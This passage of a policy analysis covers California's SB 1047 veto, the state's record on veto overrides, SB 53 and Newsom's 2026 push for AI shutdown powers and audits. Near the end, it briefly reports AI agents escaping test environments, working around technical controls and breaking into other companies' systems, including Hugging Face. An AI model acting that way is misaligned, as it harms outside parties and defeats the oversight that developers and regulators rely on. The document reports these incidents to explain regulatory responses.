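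Newsom next complained that the bill ignored how people use a model. He wrote that it did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. This description is fair, but what it describes is not clearly a flaw. The bill was about disasters, and ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* gives the examples of destroying the state's electric grid and building chemical weapons. A general-purpose model that can help with such an attack is dangerous even if nearly all its customers use it to write emails. Rules based on use work better for harms like biased hiring, where the regulator can identify the employer, than for deliberate misuse by someone who hides what they are doing.

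He also thought there was too little evidence. He wrote that regulation should be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and should keep pace with the technology. He pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing and to risk analyses that state agencies were carrying out under his 2023 executive order.

Wiener called the veto a setback, according to Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill*. The Verge reported his reply that it left companies "aiming to create an extremely powerful technology" with no binding restrictions from US policymakers, while Congress remained paralysed. The federal guidance was voluntary, so it did not resolve his objection. Wiener and Newsom disagreed over whether a state should impose binding rules while evidence was still emerging or wait for more.

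In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Teri Olle, who directed one of the three groups, said separately that Newsom had given up the country's most promising opportunity for guardrails on AI development (Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024)).

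Newsom still conceded a good deal to them. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and for clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He said California had a role in regulating the technology's national security risks, and accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. He also promised to work with the legislature on the problem. On the strictness scale used earlier to work out coalitions, this puts his ideal point above the status quo, but not close enough to SB 1047 for him to sign it.

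Newsom did not say which amendments would have won his signature, so legislators had to guess. They could have met his objection about model size by changing the bill's definition of covered models, but no redrafting could meet his demand for more evidence, and he would decide when there was enough.

### Whether the legislature could still have overridden him

The veto came four weeks after the legislature began its final recess, but the rules still allowed an override. According to the text in Justia's *California Constitution*, the August 31 deadline for passing bills does not apply to bills passed after a veto.

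The 60-day limit on considering a veto, in Joint Rule 58.5, did not prevent an override vote either. Days in joint recess do not count toward the limit, and the joint rules for 2023–24, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023), made all of September 1 to November 30 a joint recess, so the 60 days had not started. The real deadline was the end of the two-year session on November 30, 62 days after the veto. In its file for October 8, the California State Senate (2024) still listed SB 1047 among the vetoes awaiting consideration, with 27 votes required.

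To hold a vote, though, the legislature would have had to call itself back from recess, as Micheli explains. Joint Rule 52 sets out how:

1. The Senate's president pro tempore and the Assembly's speaker can recall both houses by a joint proclamation, without a vote of the members.
2. If the leaders don't act on their own, ten or more members can submit a request, and the leaders have ten days to respond.
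3. If either leader refuses, ten or more members can petition the full membership. Both houses then return if two-thirds of the members of each agree.

Members had time to petition for a session. If they had filed a request at the start of October, they could have had a refusal by the middle of the month and a session by early November. But the petition takes 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, the same numbers as the override, so it helps only a coalition that already has the votes to win. For a coalition still short of those numbers, the two leaders decided whether there would be a vote, which made them veto players over the override. Speaker Rivas had voted for SB 1047, but he and the Senate's leader, Mike McGuire, did not recall the legislature. Members were back in Sacramento that October for a special session that Newsom had called on gasoline prices, but a special session can deal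 only with its stated subject.

If SB 1047 had reached Newsom by mid-August, he would have had to decide within the usual 12 days, while the legislature was still sitting, but the Assembly was still amending the bill on August 22.

### Why the bill failed

A shortage of votes explains at most part of why the legislature didn't override the veto. If the six missing Assembly votes had been the only obstacle, the Senate could have voted to override and pressed the Assembly to follow, or the leaders could have tried to find the six votes. Instead, the bill's recorded history ends on the day of the veto, with the Senate's consideration still pending. CalMatters noted that month that the legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979, so Newsom had little reason to fear an override, regardless of the roll calls.

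The governor's judgement explains more. He could stop the bill alone, he gave policy reasons for his veto, and he signed a milder bill the next year. But his stated reasons may not be the ones that mattered most to him. The first objection in his veto message, that the law would cover only the largest models, did not stop him from signing SB 53. Less than two weeks before the veto, he told a Salesforce conference that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and modify. That concern was much closer to what the bill's industry opponents were saying, but he left it out of the message.

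The evidence that national politics drove the veto is circumstantial. Prominent Democrats in Washington asked for a veto, and Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, had reasons to please them and the technology industry's donors. But the record would look much the same if he had simply found their arguments convincing. He also rejected in writing the claim that California should stay out of AI regulation and committed to further work on legislation, neither of which he needed to do if he only wanted to satisfy the bill's opponents.

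The bill's design is hard to separate from the governor's judgement, because he was judging the design. The August amendments, which removed the perjury clause and the new regulator, give some idea of how much the design mattered. They brought Anthropic close to supporting the bill, but the Chamber of Commerce still opposed it and Newsom still vetoed it. The shutdown duty and the outside audits survived the amendments, and SB 53 became law without either. Those two provisions are therefore plausible reasons for the veto, although Newsom did not object to either by name.

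## Judging whether a California override is possible

The California legislature has not overridden a veto of a whole bill since the summer of 1979, and it let the veto of SB 1047 stand too. Many of the bills vetoed in that time had more support than SB 1047, which was six Assembly votes short of two-thirds. Counting votes can therefore rule out an override, but showing that one is likely requires other evidence.

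### The record since 1979

Micheli's *Data on California Veto Overrides* gives the most exact dates. In July 1979 the legislature overrode Governor Jerry Brown twice within 11 days, first on a retroactive pay rise for state employees and then on AB 580, which restricted insurance sales by bank holding companies. The last override came in February 1980, when the legislature overrode his veto of a single appropriation in SB 190. California's governor can strike out one item of spending and sign the rest of a bill.

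That is why some accounts date the last override to 1979 and others to 1980. An AI safety bill is not a budget item, so 1979 is the relevant date. The totals also vary, probably because the sources count budget items differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Once California's governor vetoes a bill, lawmakers almost never challenge the decision* (2018) cites a March 1980 newspaper report of four overrides in eight months, one more than Micheli's dates account for. Vassar's *Blakeslee Attempts Veto Override* (2012) lists three under 1979 and none under 1980.

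Later attempts all failed, some of them narrowly:

| Date | Governor | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1979 | Brown (D) | Pay for state employees | Override |
| July 1979 | Brown (D) | Insurance sales by banks | Override |
| February 1980 | Brown (D) | A budget item | Override |
| 1984 | Deukmejian (R) | School construction bonds | Senate voted to override, Assembly did not |
| 1987 | Deukmejian (R) | School funding | Senate 24–12, three votes short |
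| 1994 | Wilson (R) | Deportation of prisoners | Senate 27–12, Assembly refused to debate it |
| 2012 | Brown (D) | State parks | Senate 13–22, fourteen votes short |

In 1987 the Democrats in the California Senate needed three Republican votes to override a veto by Governor George Deukmejian. Schmidt (1987) reported in *Calif. Senate Fails To Override Veto* that all 12 Republicans who voted backed the governor.

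The 1994 attempt came closest. The bill would have handed prisoners who were in the country illegally to federal authorities for deportation, and it had passed the legislature the previous summer without a dissenting vote. Governor Pete Wilson lobbied hard to save his veto. All 22 Senate Democrats, two independents and three Republicans voted to override, exactly the 27 votes required. Minutes later, Assembly Republicans and a few Democrats refused to allow debate on the override, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wilson’s Veto of Deportation Bill Stands as Override Fails*.

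The 2012 attempt had little chance. Sam Blakeslee, a Republican senator, wanted to revive his own bill on keeping state parks open, but Democrats held the Senate majority and the governorship. Mark Leno, a Democrat who opposed him, pointed out that no override had succeeded in over a generation (Los Angeles Times' *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor’s veto* (2012)). Journalists have since overlooked this vote. Capital Public Radio's *Will California Lawmakers Ever Again Override A Veto?* (2015) dated the last override vote to 2003, and CalMatters wrote in 2024 that the legislature had not attempted one since 1979.

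More than 9,400 vetoes have now been left standing. State Senate researchers had counted 8,710 over four decades by October 2021 (Los Angeles Times, *The governor's all-powerful veto*, 2021). *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (Micheli, 2025) gives yearly figures that add 637 for 2022 to 2025, which makes 9,347. In 2026, Newsom announced 24 vetoes on September 18 (*Newsom Signs 2026 Budget Act and Dozens of Bills, Vetoes 24*, 2026) and 43 on September 27 (*Newsom Signs Sweeping Slate of Bills, Vetoes 43 in Legislative Update*, 2026), so the total is at least 9,414. The legislature sent him 1,160 bills that year (CalMatters, *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto*, 2026). If he vetoed his usual 14 percent, the total is about 9,500.

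### Party loyalty

For most of this period, the simplest explanation is a shortage of votes. In 2012 the Democrats became the first party in almost eight decades to win two-thirds of the seats in both houses. Until then, a majority that wanted an override needed votes from the governor's party, whose members had reasons to stay loyal. Before the 1987 vote, the Democrats' floor leader, Barry Keene, predicted that Deukmejian would use his "political billy club" to keep Republicans in line (Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Vow Effort to Override Veto of Bill Boosting School Funds*).

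Since 2012 the Democrats have usually had the votes to override a veto, but every governor has also been a Democrat, so party loyalty may have replaced a shortage of votes as the obstacle. California's older history casts some doubt on this. Vassar's table lists 34 overrides since 1921, and in 22 of them the governor's own party controlled both houses. Seventeen of those 22 came in 1933, when a Republican legislature fought Governor James Rolph over economic policy. Of the 17 overrides in other years, five happened under a shared party, and four of those five were of Jerry Brown's vetoes. A shared party therefore makes an override less likely, but California legislatures have twice overridden a governor of their own party repeatedly within a short time.

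### Fear of retaliation

Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at three California universities, told CalMatters that governors who suffer an override tend to veto more bills, especially those of members who voted for it. In 2025 Newsom signed ten bills by Anna Caballero, a Democratic senator, according to Stocktonia (2025), and vetoed at least seven others, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2026). If she had forced an override of one of those vetoes, she would have risked losing bills that he might otherwise have signed the next year.

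But Brown, the only governor since the Second World War whom the legislature overrode more than once, went on to veto fewer bills in 1981 and 1982 than any governor in modern California history. In 1982 he vetoed only 1.8 percent of the bills he received. This is a single case, and Brown had other reasons to repair his relations with the legislature, but it suggests that an override can make a governor more careful.

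A governor's last year is another test, because he has less time left to retaliate against lawmakers. Lawmakers did become bolder in 2026, Newsom's last year. *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped in the last days* (Miller, 2026) reports that his usual tactic of making late demands on the legislature did not work as it had in earlier years. *Newsom shot down these proposals. They're back on his desk* (La, 2026) reports that lawmakers also passed new versions of proposals he had vetoed, on subjects including data centres and public employees' pay. A new bill still needs the governor's signature, so lawmakers were asking Newsom to reconsider rather than overriding him.

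Fear of the governor could explain why legislators did not override his 2025 vetoes in January 2026, when he still had a full year of their bills to sign or veto. It is a poor explanation for why they did not return to override him in October and November 2026, after he had acted on the last of their bills.

### Leaders and the calendar

An override needs floor time, and leaders have rarely offered it. In 2015 the Senate's leader, Kevin de León, ruled out override votes on that year's vetoes. In 2024 neither Speaker Rivas nor Senate leader McGuire would discuss overrides with CalMatters. McGuire had at first refused to convene the Senate for Newsom's special session on gasoline prices, so he was not simply deferring to the governor.

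Leaders' reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because some leaders have tried to override vetoes. A leader's support is close to necessary, but it isn't sufficient. Keene held a leadership post in 1987, and his override attempt failed for lack of votes. John Pérez, Assembly speaker in the early 2010s, says he tried twice to override a veto, according to Capital Public Radio. Blakeslee, a member of the minority party, got a floor vote on an override in 2012, but his colleagues voted it down.

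Dayen (2023), in *The American Prospect*, describes the legislative calendar as one obstacle to overrides. Most bills reach the governor at the end of the summer, just as lawmakers leave. In even-numbered years, a newly elected legislature replaces them before the next regular session. Dayen slightly overstates the problem by calling overrides impossible in those years, because the old legislature can call itself back into session before November 30.

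After the governor vetoes bills in an odd-numbered year, the same members return in January and can still override the vetoes. Newsom issued 517 of his first 931 vetoes in odd-numbered years, and the legislature overrode none of them. The delay may let tempers cool, as Dayen suggests, but it does not prevent a vote. The calendar therefore explains the lack of an override on SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in an even-numbered year, much better than it does the record as a whole.

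### Term limits

Pérez blames term limits, which he says moved power from the legislature to the governor. He calls the override a muscle that can "atrophy through lack of use". Members who have only a few years in the Capitol may not want to spend them fighting a governor, and few of them have seen an override attempted.

Term limits did not start California's long run without an override, because voters adopted them in 1990, a decade after the last override. They may have made attempts rarer, since the Senate held override votes in 1984, 1987 and 1994 but seldom afterwards. In 2012 voters changed the limits to give members more time to build experience in one house, and the Los Angeles Times suggested in 2018 that this might shift power back to the legislature. Newsom then served almost eight years without an override.

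### Votes that cost nothing

Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told CalMatters that legislators are often happy to let the governor kill a bill so that they don't have to vote against it. If he is right, the yes votes on a bill overstate how many members want it to become law.

Voting records support him. Democrats hardly ever vote no. Only 25 bills failed because of no votes in the 2023–24 session, and Republicans had written 23 of them (CalMatters). Another 27 died because too many members had no vote recorded. A Democrat's yes vote on a fellow Democrat's bill may therefore be little more than a courtesy.

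Cost is one reason members may welcome a veto. Lawmakers vote on bills one at a time, while the governor has to balance the budget, and Micheli's analysis found that Newsom gave budget concerns as the reason for 30 percent of his 2024 vetoes. Juan Alanis, a Republican Assembly member, told CalMatters that he could see the governor's point about the cost of a bill Alanis had written, which had passed the Senate unanimously.

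Such support can shrink quickly. In 1994, a bill that had passed without a dissenting vote got only 27 of 39 votes when senators had to defy the governor. But all 12 who voted to sustain the veto were Republicans, as was the governor, so party loyalty explains the drop at least as well as a general reluctance to defy governors.

Kousser's explanation is probably the best one for routine bills since 2012. It works less well for bills that their authors spend years fighting over, where the rarity of overrides is itself an obstacle. Vassar writes that people in the Capitol see an override as a significant insult to the governor. An override is an ordinary disagreement in a state that has several a year, but California's next one would be its first in more than 45 years. Members who attempted it would face consequences for breaking the custom as well as for opposing the governor on that bill.

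### Wiener's case for using the power occasionally

Senator Wiener argued in October 2024 that the legislature should be willing to override vetoes "from time to time". His example was his bill to license pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices between insurers and manufacturers. The Assembly had passed the pharmacy bill 70–0 and the Senate 38–2, and Newsom vetoed it in the same week as Wiener's SB 1047.

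Wiener argued that the legislature is a co-equal branch of government and should use its override power periodically, on important issues. He accepted that it is better to settle differences with the governor beforehand, but in this case he saw nothing left to settle. He did not ask for a vote, but Susan Bonilla of the California Pharmacists Association, which sponsored the bill, called for an override. She said that supporters had already spent years working through committees and state agencies, and that patients could not wait while they did it again.

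A bargaining argument also supports his position. As long as a governor is sure the legislature won't override a veto, it can get only what the governor will sign. One successful override, even on a minor bill, would make the threat of others believable. Dayen proposed starting with a 2023 bill capping insulin co-payments at $35 a month, which had passed 79–0 and 39–0 and would have cost the state budget nothing. Brown's behaviour after 1980 is some evidence that this would work. He told the Los Angeles Times in 2012 that he followed a spirit of "comity" towards the legislature, and by then he was also negotiating over bills well before they reached him.

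Alanis thought the legislature might be able to override only so many times, and would save the option for issues such as public safety. Members who think this way will want the first override to be on a popular bill with few powerful opponents, so a frontier AI bill that the state's largest technology companies oppose is close to the worst choice.

### Where overrides are common

Overrides are routine in a few states. In the 2025–26 sessions, legislatures in nine states overrode at least one veto, according to MultiState figures from June 2026, when about a fifth of states were still in session. Six states require only a simple majority to override a veto, seven require three-fifths and 37 require two-thirds.

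| State | Share needed | Governor and legislature | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Majority | Opposing parties | Almost every veto, 2025–26 |
| Kansas | Two-thirds | Opposing parties | About two-thirds of vetoes, 2025–26 |
| Oklahoma | Two-thirds | Same party | At least one, 2025–26 |
| Hawaii | Two-thirds | Same party | At least one, 2021 |
| Arkansas | Majority | Same party | At least one, 2021 |
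| Colorado | Two-thirds | Same party | None by June, 2025–26 |
| California | Two-thirds | Same party | None since February 1980 |

Kentucky's low threshold makes overrides easy, but Kansas's legislature overrides often even though it needs the same two-thirds vote that California requires. Kansas and Kentucky both have Republican legislatures and Democratic governors, so the majorities can override without embarrassing their own party, and their voters may reward them for it. California hasn't had a Republican governor since Democrats reached two-thirds of the legislature, so nobody knows how readily today's legislature would override one.

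Legislators in Oklahoma, Hawaii and Arkansas have overridden governors of their own party, though only Arkansas lets a simple majority do so. The Hawaii bill changed how the state funds tourism, and the Arkansas bill banned gender reassignment treatments for minors. These cases are better guides to California than Kansas is, and they suggest that same-party overrides happen occasionally. Colorado is an even better comparison, and its legislature overrode no vetoes despite having the highest veto rate in the country under one-party Democratic control.

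### Whether a larger majority makes a veto less likely

Judging by the 2024 figures, a lopsided vote doesn't seem to discourage a veto, though sponsors often hope it will even when nobody expects an override. Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills he received, and 170 of those 189 (90 percent) had passed both houses by two-thirds. SB 1047 was one of the 19 that had not.

These numbers can't settle the question, because they describe only the vetoed bills. If 90 percent of the bills he signed had also passed by two-thirds, then bills with and without such majorities faced exactly the same risk. What matters is the share of the 1,017 signed bills that had two-thirds in both houses, and CalMatters' analysis did not cover those. If that share is *s*, the veto rates are:

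- with two-thirds in both houses: 170 ÷ (170 + 1,017*s*)
- without: 19 ÷ (19 + 1,017(1 − *s*))

Two plausible values of *s* give opposite answers.

| Assumed share of signed bills with two-thirds | Veto rate with two-thirds | Veto rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 170 of 984, or 17.3 percent | 19 of 222, or 8.6 percent |
| 95 percent | 170 of 1,136, or 15.0 percent | 19 of 70, or 27.1 percent |

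A bill with a large majority was twice as likely to be vetoed as one without in the first case, and little more than half as likely in the second. The two veto rates are equal, at 15.7 percent, when *s* is about 90 percent.

Washington State gives a rough idea of the true value. Of the 381 bills its legislature passed in 2024, 89 percent won at least ten Republican votes and 81 percent won a majority of the Republicans, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Nearly 96 percent of bills passed in 2024 received bipartisan support* (2024). With every Democrat in favour, a bill there needed about 12 Republicans to reach two-thirds in both chambers, so the share that did so was probably between those two figures. California's share is likely to be higher, somewhere near 90 percent, because its Democrats could reach two-thirds without any Republicans. Only around that level is even the direction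 of the effect unclear.

Someone could find the real share by going through the 1,017 roll calls, but it would need careful interpretation. Business groups often oppose the bills that pass narrowly in California, and a governor may veto those bills over the same objections, whatever the margin. Bills that pass unanimously include many small spending programmes, which governors veto to save money. A fairer test would compare similar bills on either side of 54 Assembly votes. If governors worry about overrides, the veto rate should drop at 54 votes. California has gone more than 45 years without an override, so there is little reason to expect a drop.

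Research on governors helps only indirectly. McGrath and colleagues found that governors get more of the budgets they propose where overrides need a larger share of votes, which implies that the threat of an override restrains some governors. But their finding concerns the threshold in each state's law, not the size of the majority behind a bill. Klarner and Karch explain how many vetoes governors issue, not which bills they veto.

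A huge majority does not guarantee the governor's signature. In 2015, Governor Brown vetoed a bill that would have let terminally ill patients use experimental drugs, after it passed 76–2 and 40–0. In New York, Governor Hochul vetoed a nearly unanimous bill in 2026. For an AI safety bill, going from 48 to 54 Assembly votes would remove one obstacle to an override, but it is unknown whether it would also make the governor more likely to sign.

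### Signs that an override has become a real threat

The California Senate automatically lists its vetoed bills for possible reconsideration, so a bill's presence on the list is not a sign that an override is likely. The list uses routine wording about whether each bill shall "become a law notwithstanding the objections" of the governor, as in the file that the California Senate (2025) published in October 2025. In January 2026 the packet for that list held 49 bills. One was SB 7, on employers' use of automated decision systems, which had passed the Senate with 28 votes and the Assembly with 45, nine short of the number needed for an override. Another was SB 5, on farmland and local taxes, which had cleared both thresholds, passing 33–6 in the Senate and 67–2 in the Assembly. Neither became law over the veto.

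Public commitments to override, made after a veto, are much stronger evidence than votes cast for the bill before it. An observer can count the named members who say they will vote to override against the 27 votes needed in the Senate and the 54 needed in the Assembly. Commitments from Democrats with many bills awaiting the governor's decision are the most informative, because those members have the most to lose. Commitments in only one house are weak evidence, as the 1994 attempt showed.

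A leader who schedules a vote, or privately asks members how they would vote, is a better sign that an override is possible than one who only criticises the veto. So is a procedural step that only makes sense if an override is being considered, such as recalling the legislature from recess or extending the time limit. In 1994 aides to the bill's author planned to propose a 15-day extension after the Assembly balked.

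The date a bill reaches the governor is an early clue to whether an override is possible. The 1979 overrides came in July and the 1987 attempt in April. Supporters who get a bill to the governor in the spring or early summer force a decision while members are still in Sacramento, which may mean they are preparing to contest a veto. If a bill arrives in September of an even-numbered year, members would have to be called back to override a veto, so talk of an override deserves more scepticism.

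An outside campaign for an override would also be new. Dayen wrote in 2023 that in more than a decade of covering California politics he had never seen an outside group call for one. Bonilla's appeal a year later was therefore unusual, but it came from only one trade association. Unions or other groups that help elect Democrats could make members more willing to vote for an override if they promised to defend those who defied the governor.

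The governor's behaviour may be the most reliable sign, since governors have good information about the votes. Wilson lobbied senators hard in 1994 because he might lose. A governor who starts calling individual members after a veto, or offers the bill's author a compromise within days, probably thinks an override is possible. The governor's political weakness also matters. In 1980 lawmakers saw Brown as more interested in running for president than in governing. Steve Boilard, a political analyst at Sacramento State, suggested in 2015 that a less powerful governor might tempt the legislature to try again. California's next governor takes office in January 2027. An override of any bill, however minor, would change the odds for other bills.

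## Getting the California governor's agreement after SB 1047

SB 1047 got seven more Assembly votes than it needed to become law with Newsom's signature, but six fewer than it needed for an override. After the veto, Senator Wiener and the bill's sponsors had more to gain from learning what Newsom would sign than from seeking votes to override him. Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

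### A working group of the governor's choosing

When Newsom announced the veto, he also said that a group of academics would advise California on frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then head of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. In a release from the Governor of California (2025), Newsom thanked the experts who had "responded to my call".

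The group drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations, which partly addressed Newsom's complaint about missing evidence. It outlined a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, traces SB 53's design to the working group.

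Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill, with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July, after the working group had reported, he added requirements that developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, as did Secure AI Project.

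The working group gave legislators a better idea of what Newsom would accept before they voted, which reduced the uncertainty that Cameron blames for many vetoes. Newsom had not promised to follow its advice, but vetoing a bill built on it would have meant rejecting experts he had picked. The arrangement also had drawbacks for supporters, because Newsom had chosen the advisers and opponents could more easily attack anything in the bill that went beyond their advice.

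The bargaining also continued after the experts had finished. Wiener amended SB 53 to answer opponents' concerns even after the Assembly's privacy committee had passed it 10–0. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. For example, the July version protected both employees and contractors who reported dangers, but the final law does not cover contractors.

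Yes votes on SB 53 are weaker evidence of whether members would override a veto than yes votes on SB 1047, even where they exceed the override threshold. SB 53's approach came from the governor's own advisers, so members who supported it ran little risk of defying him.

### SB 53 and the veto message

Newsom's veto message gives a list of complaints against which to check the second bill.

| Newsom's point in 2024 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Outcome |
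|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting models by computing power and cost misses smaller dangerous ones | Covered models above thresholds for computing and cost | Covers models above a computing threshold, with the heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in revenue | Not met |
| The bill ignored how people use a model | Same duties whatever the use | Much the same, though developers report intended uses | Barely met |
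| It put strict standards on basic functions | Banned release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban; developers write and publish their own safety frameworks | Met by dropping the ban |
| Rules need an empirical basis | Imposed duties before much evidence existed | Uses disclosure and incident reports to gather evidence | Largely met |
| The state needs safety protocols and enforceable consequences | Protocols, with lawsuits by the attorney general | Frameworks, with civil penalties that the attorney general can seek | Survived in a milder form |

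Newsom's first objection, about model size, had the least effect on the new bill. The bill changed the burden on developers far more than it changed which developers were covered. This suggests that the burden stopped him from signing SB 1047 in 2024.

The governor had also asked for rules that keep pace with the technology. SB 53 arguably does this less well than SB 1047, because it lacks the earlier bill's yearly update of which models the law covers. The July 2025 version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so updating the definition takes a new bill that both houses and the governor agree to.

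Two years after the veto, Newsom asked for the shutdown duty and outside audits that SB 53 had left out.

### Whether the veto produced a law or delayed one

The veto may have led to a weaker law that could pass, SB 53. The law has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, and *Trust but Verify* credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Fewer states might have copied a stricter law, which would also have given companies more reason to fight it in court.

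But SB 1047 had passed the legislature too. Only Newsom needed a weaker bill, so this reading just means that he got a law he was willing to sign.

On the other reading, the governor's veto delayed protections he later wanted, the shutdown duty and the outside audits. If the legislature adopts similar duties in an ordinary bill in 2027, they will take effect on January 1, 2028, two years after SB 1047's audits would have begun.

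It is harder to show that the delay did damage. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents could now work around technical controls. A shutdown capability helps only once somebody notices a problem, and an annual audit might or might not have found the weak test environment. SB 1047 could have made the incident less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

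Which reading is right depends on whether SB 53 is compared with no law or with SB 1047. It was a gain over no law, which was the realistic alternative for Wiener once Newsom had refused SB 1047. But Californians lost at least two years of the audits and shutdown duties they would have had if Newsom had signed the earlier bill. Protection for contractors is a small example of the delay. Wiener included it in the July 2025 bill, it was later dropped, and in November 2026 Newsom's own agencies recommended it.

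### Newsom's reversal in 2026

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend new AI safety measures by November 16. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, lists what he asked for:

- a way to require a "kill switch" for emergencies
- outside safety evaluators at AI companies
- independent verification of the safety frameworks that state law already requires
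- wider incident reporting, to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents"

The order did not itself require a shutoff, as CBS News pointed out in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, but it told agencies to speed up work on two laws Newsom had just signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. It became law even though the Assembly Appropriations Committee had sent it back to the Rules Committee in August. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

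Newsom was responding to the events of the previous few weeks. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown, and other industry leaders had backed him.

The agencies published their 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised them as outside experts. The summary in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) shows that the agencies went well beyond SB 1047 in places. SB 1047 left shutdowns to developers, but the agencies also want the state to be able to order one. The state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system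 that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story. Newsweek describes the power as several layers of intervention rather than a single switch.

The agencies recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that companies do not pick their own. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Companies would have to report most serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the deadline for imminent catastrophic risks would stay at 24 hours.

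The most novel proposal would give the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successors without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI research. But the agencies wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." *Newsom*, from the campaign site AI Special Session, quotes this line and disagrees with it.

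Newsom may have changed his mind because of new evidence, presidential ambitions, or both. In 2024 he said he wanted rules based on evidence, and by 2026 there was more of it. He is also leaving office, and CalMatters describes a presidential run as widely expected. He promoted the report in Washington and used its release to attack President Trump for leaving AI companies to regulate themselves, but a governor persuaded only by the incident reports would have done much the same.

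Either explanation fits the case in the worked example where the status quo falls. In the model, a modest first law can also make a stronger second one harder to pass, but SB 53 didn't have that effect on Newsom. Within a year of the law taking effect, he was asking for much more, although nobody yet knows whether the legislature will pass it.

### The special session that needs willing leaders

Newsom raised the idea of a special session in September, and in December he still called it the ideal way to pass the new measures. He had little time, because the new legislature takes its seats on December 7 and his term ends on January 4, 2027. California's constitution bars either house from acting on a regular-session bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-fourths of the members waive the rule. Without a waiver, a bill introduced on December 7 would have to wait until January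 7, three days after Newsom leaves. A waiver takes 30 senators and 60 Assembly members, more than an override does.

The waiting period does not apply in special sessions, so a special session is the governor's only practical way to sign these measures himself. He can call one alone, but he cannot make the legislature pass anything. In late November he was "ready to go" but wanted legislative leaders to sign on first, according to *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) in Focal News, a minor local outlet. His caution makes sense because in 2024 the Senate's leader at first refused to convene for his special session on gasoline prices.

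Outside groups pressed Newsom anyway. AI Special Session asked supporters to telephone him and legislators, and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on audits of AI companies, urged him to call a session or use his existing powers. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) collects such statements from a release by the governor's office. The absence of critics there is therefore not evidence of how much opposition a bill would face.

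On December 1, Newsom told a Politico event in San Francisco that he would issue another executive order the following week. It would let agencies "fast-track their administrative work" on laws he thought could pass within months, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). As of December 5, before that week began, he had not issued it. The order could prepare agencies for new duties on developers, but the legislature would have to create those duties. When a reporter asked whether he was trying to influence his successor, Newsom bristled and said he was leading his own administration.

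### Becerra's position

Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, won the November election for governor. In September, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would endorse the guidelines in Newsom's order, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

After the election he said much more, calling the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promising to move quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He also said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". This is a strong public commitment on the two subjects SB 53 left out, and breaking it would embarrass him.

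The commitment is still to subjects, not to a specific bill. His list did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement, which may be the hardest part for developers to accept. "Independent verification" could mean that the state assigns auditors or that companies hire them. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that contained safety protocols and enforceable consequences, although he too wanted both.

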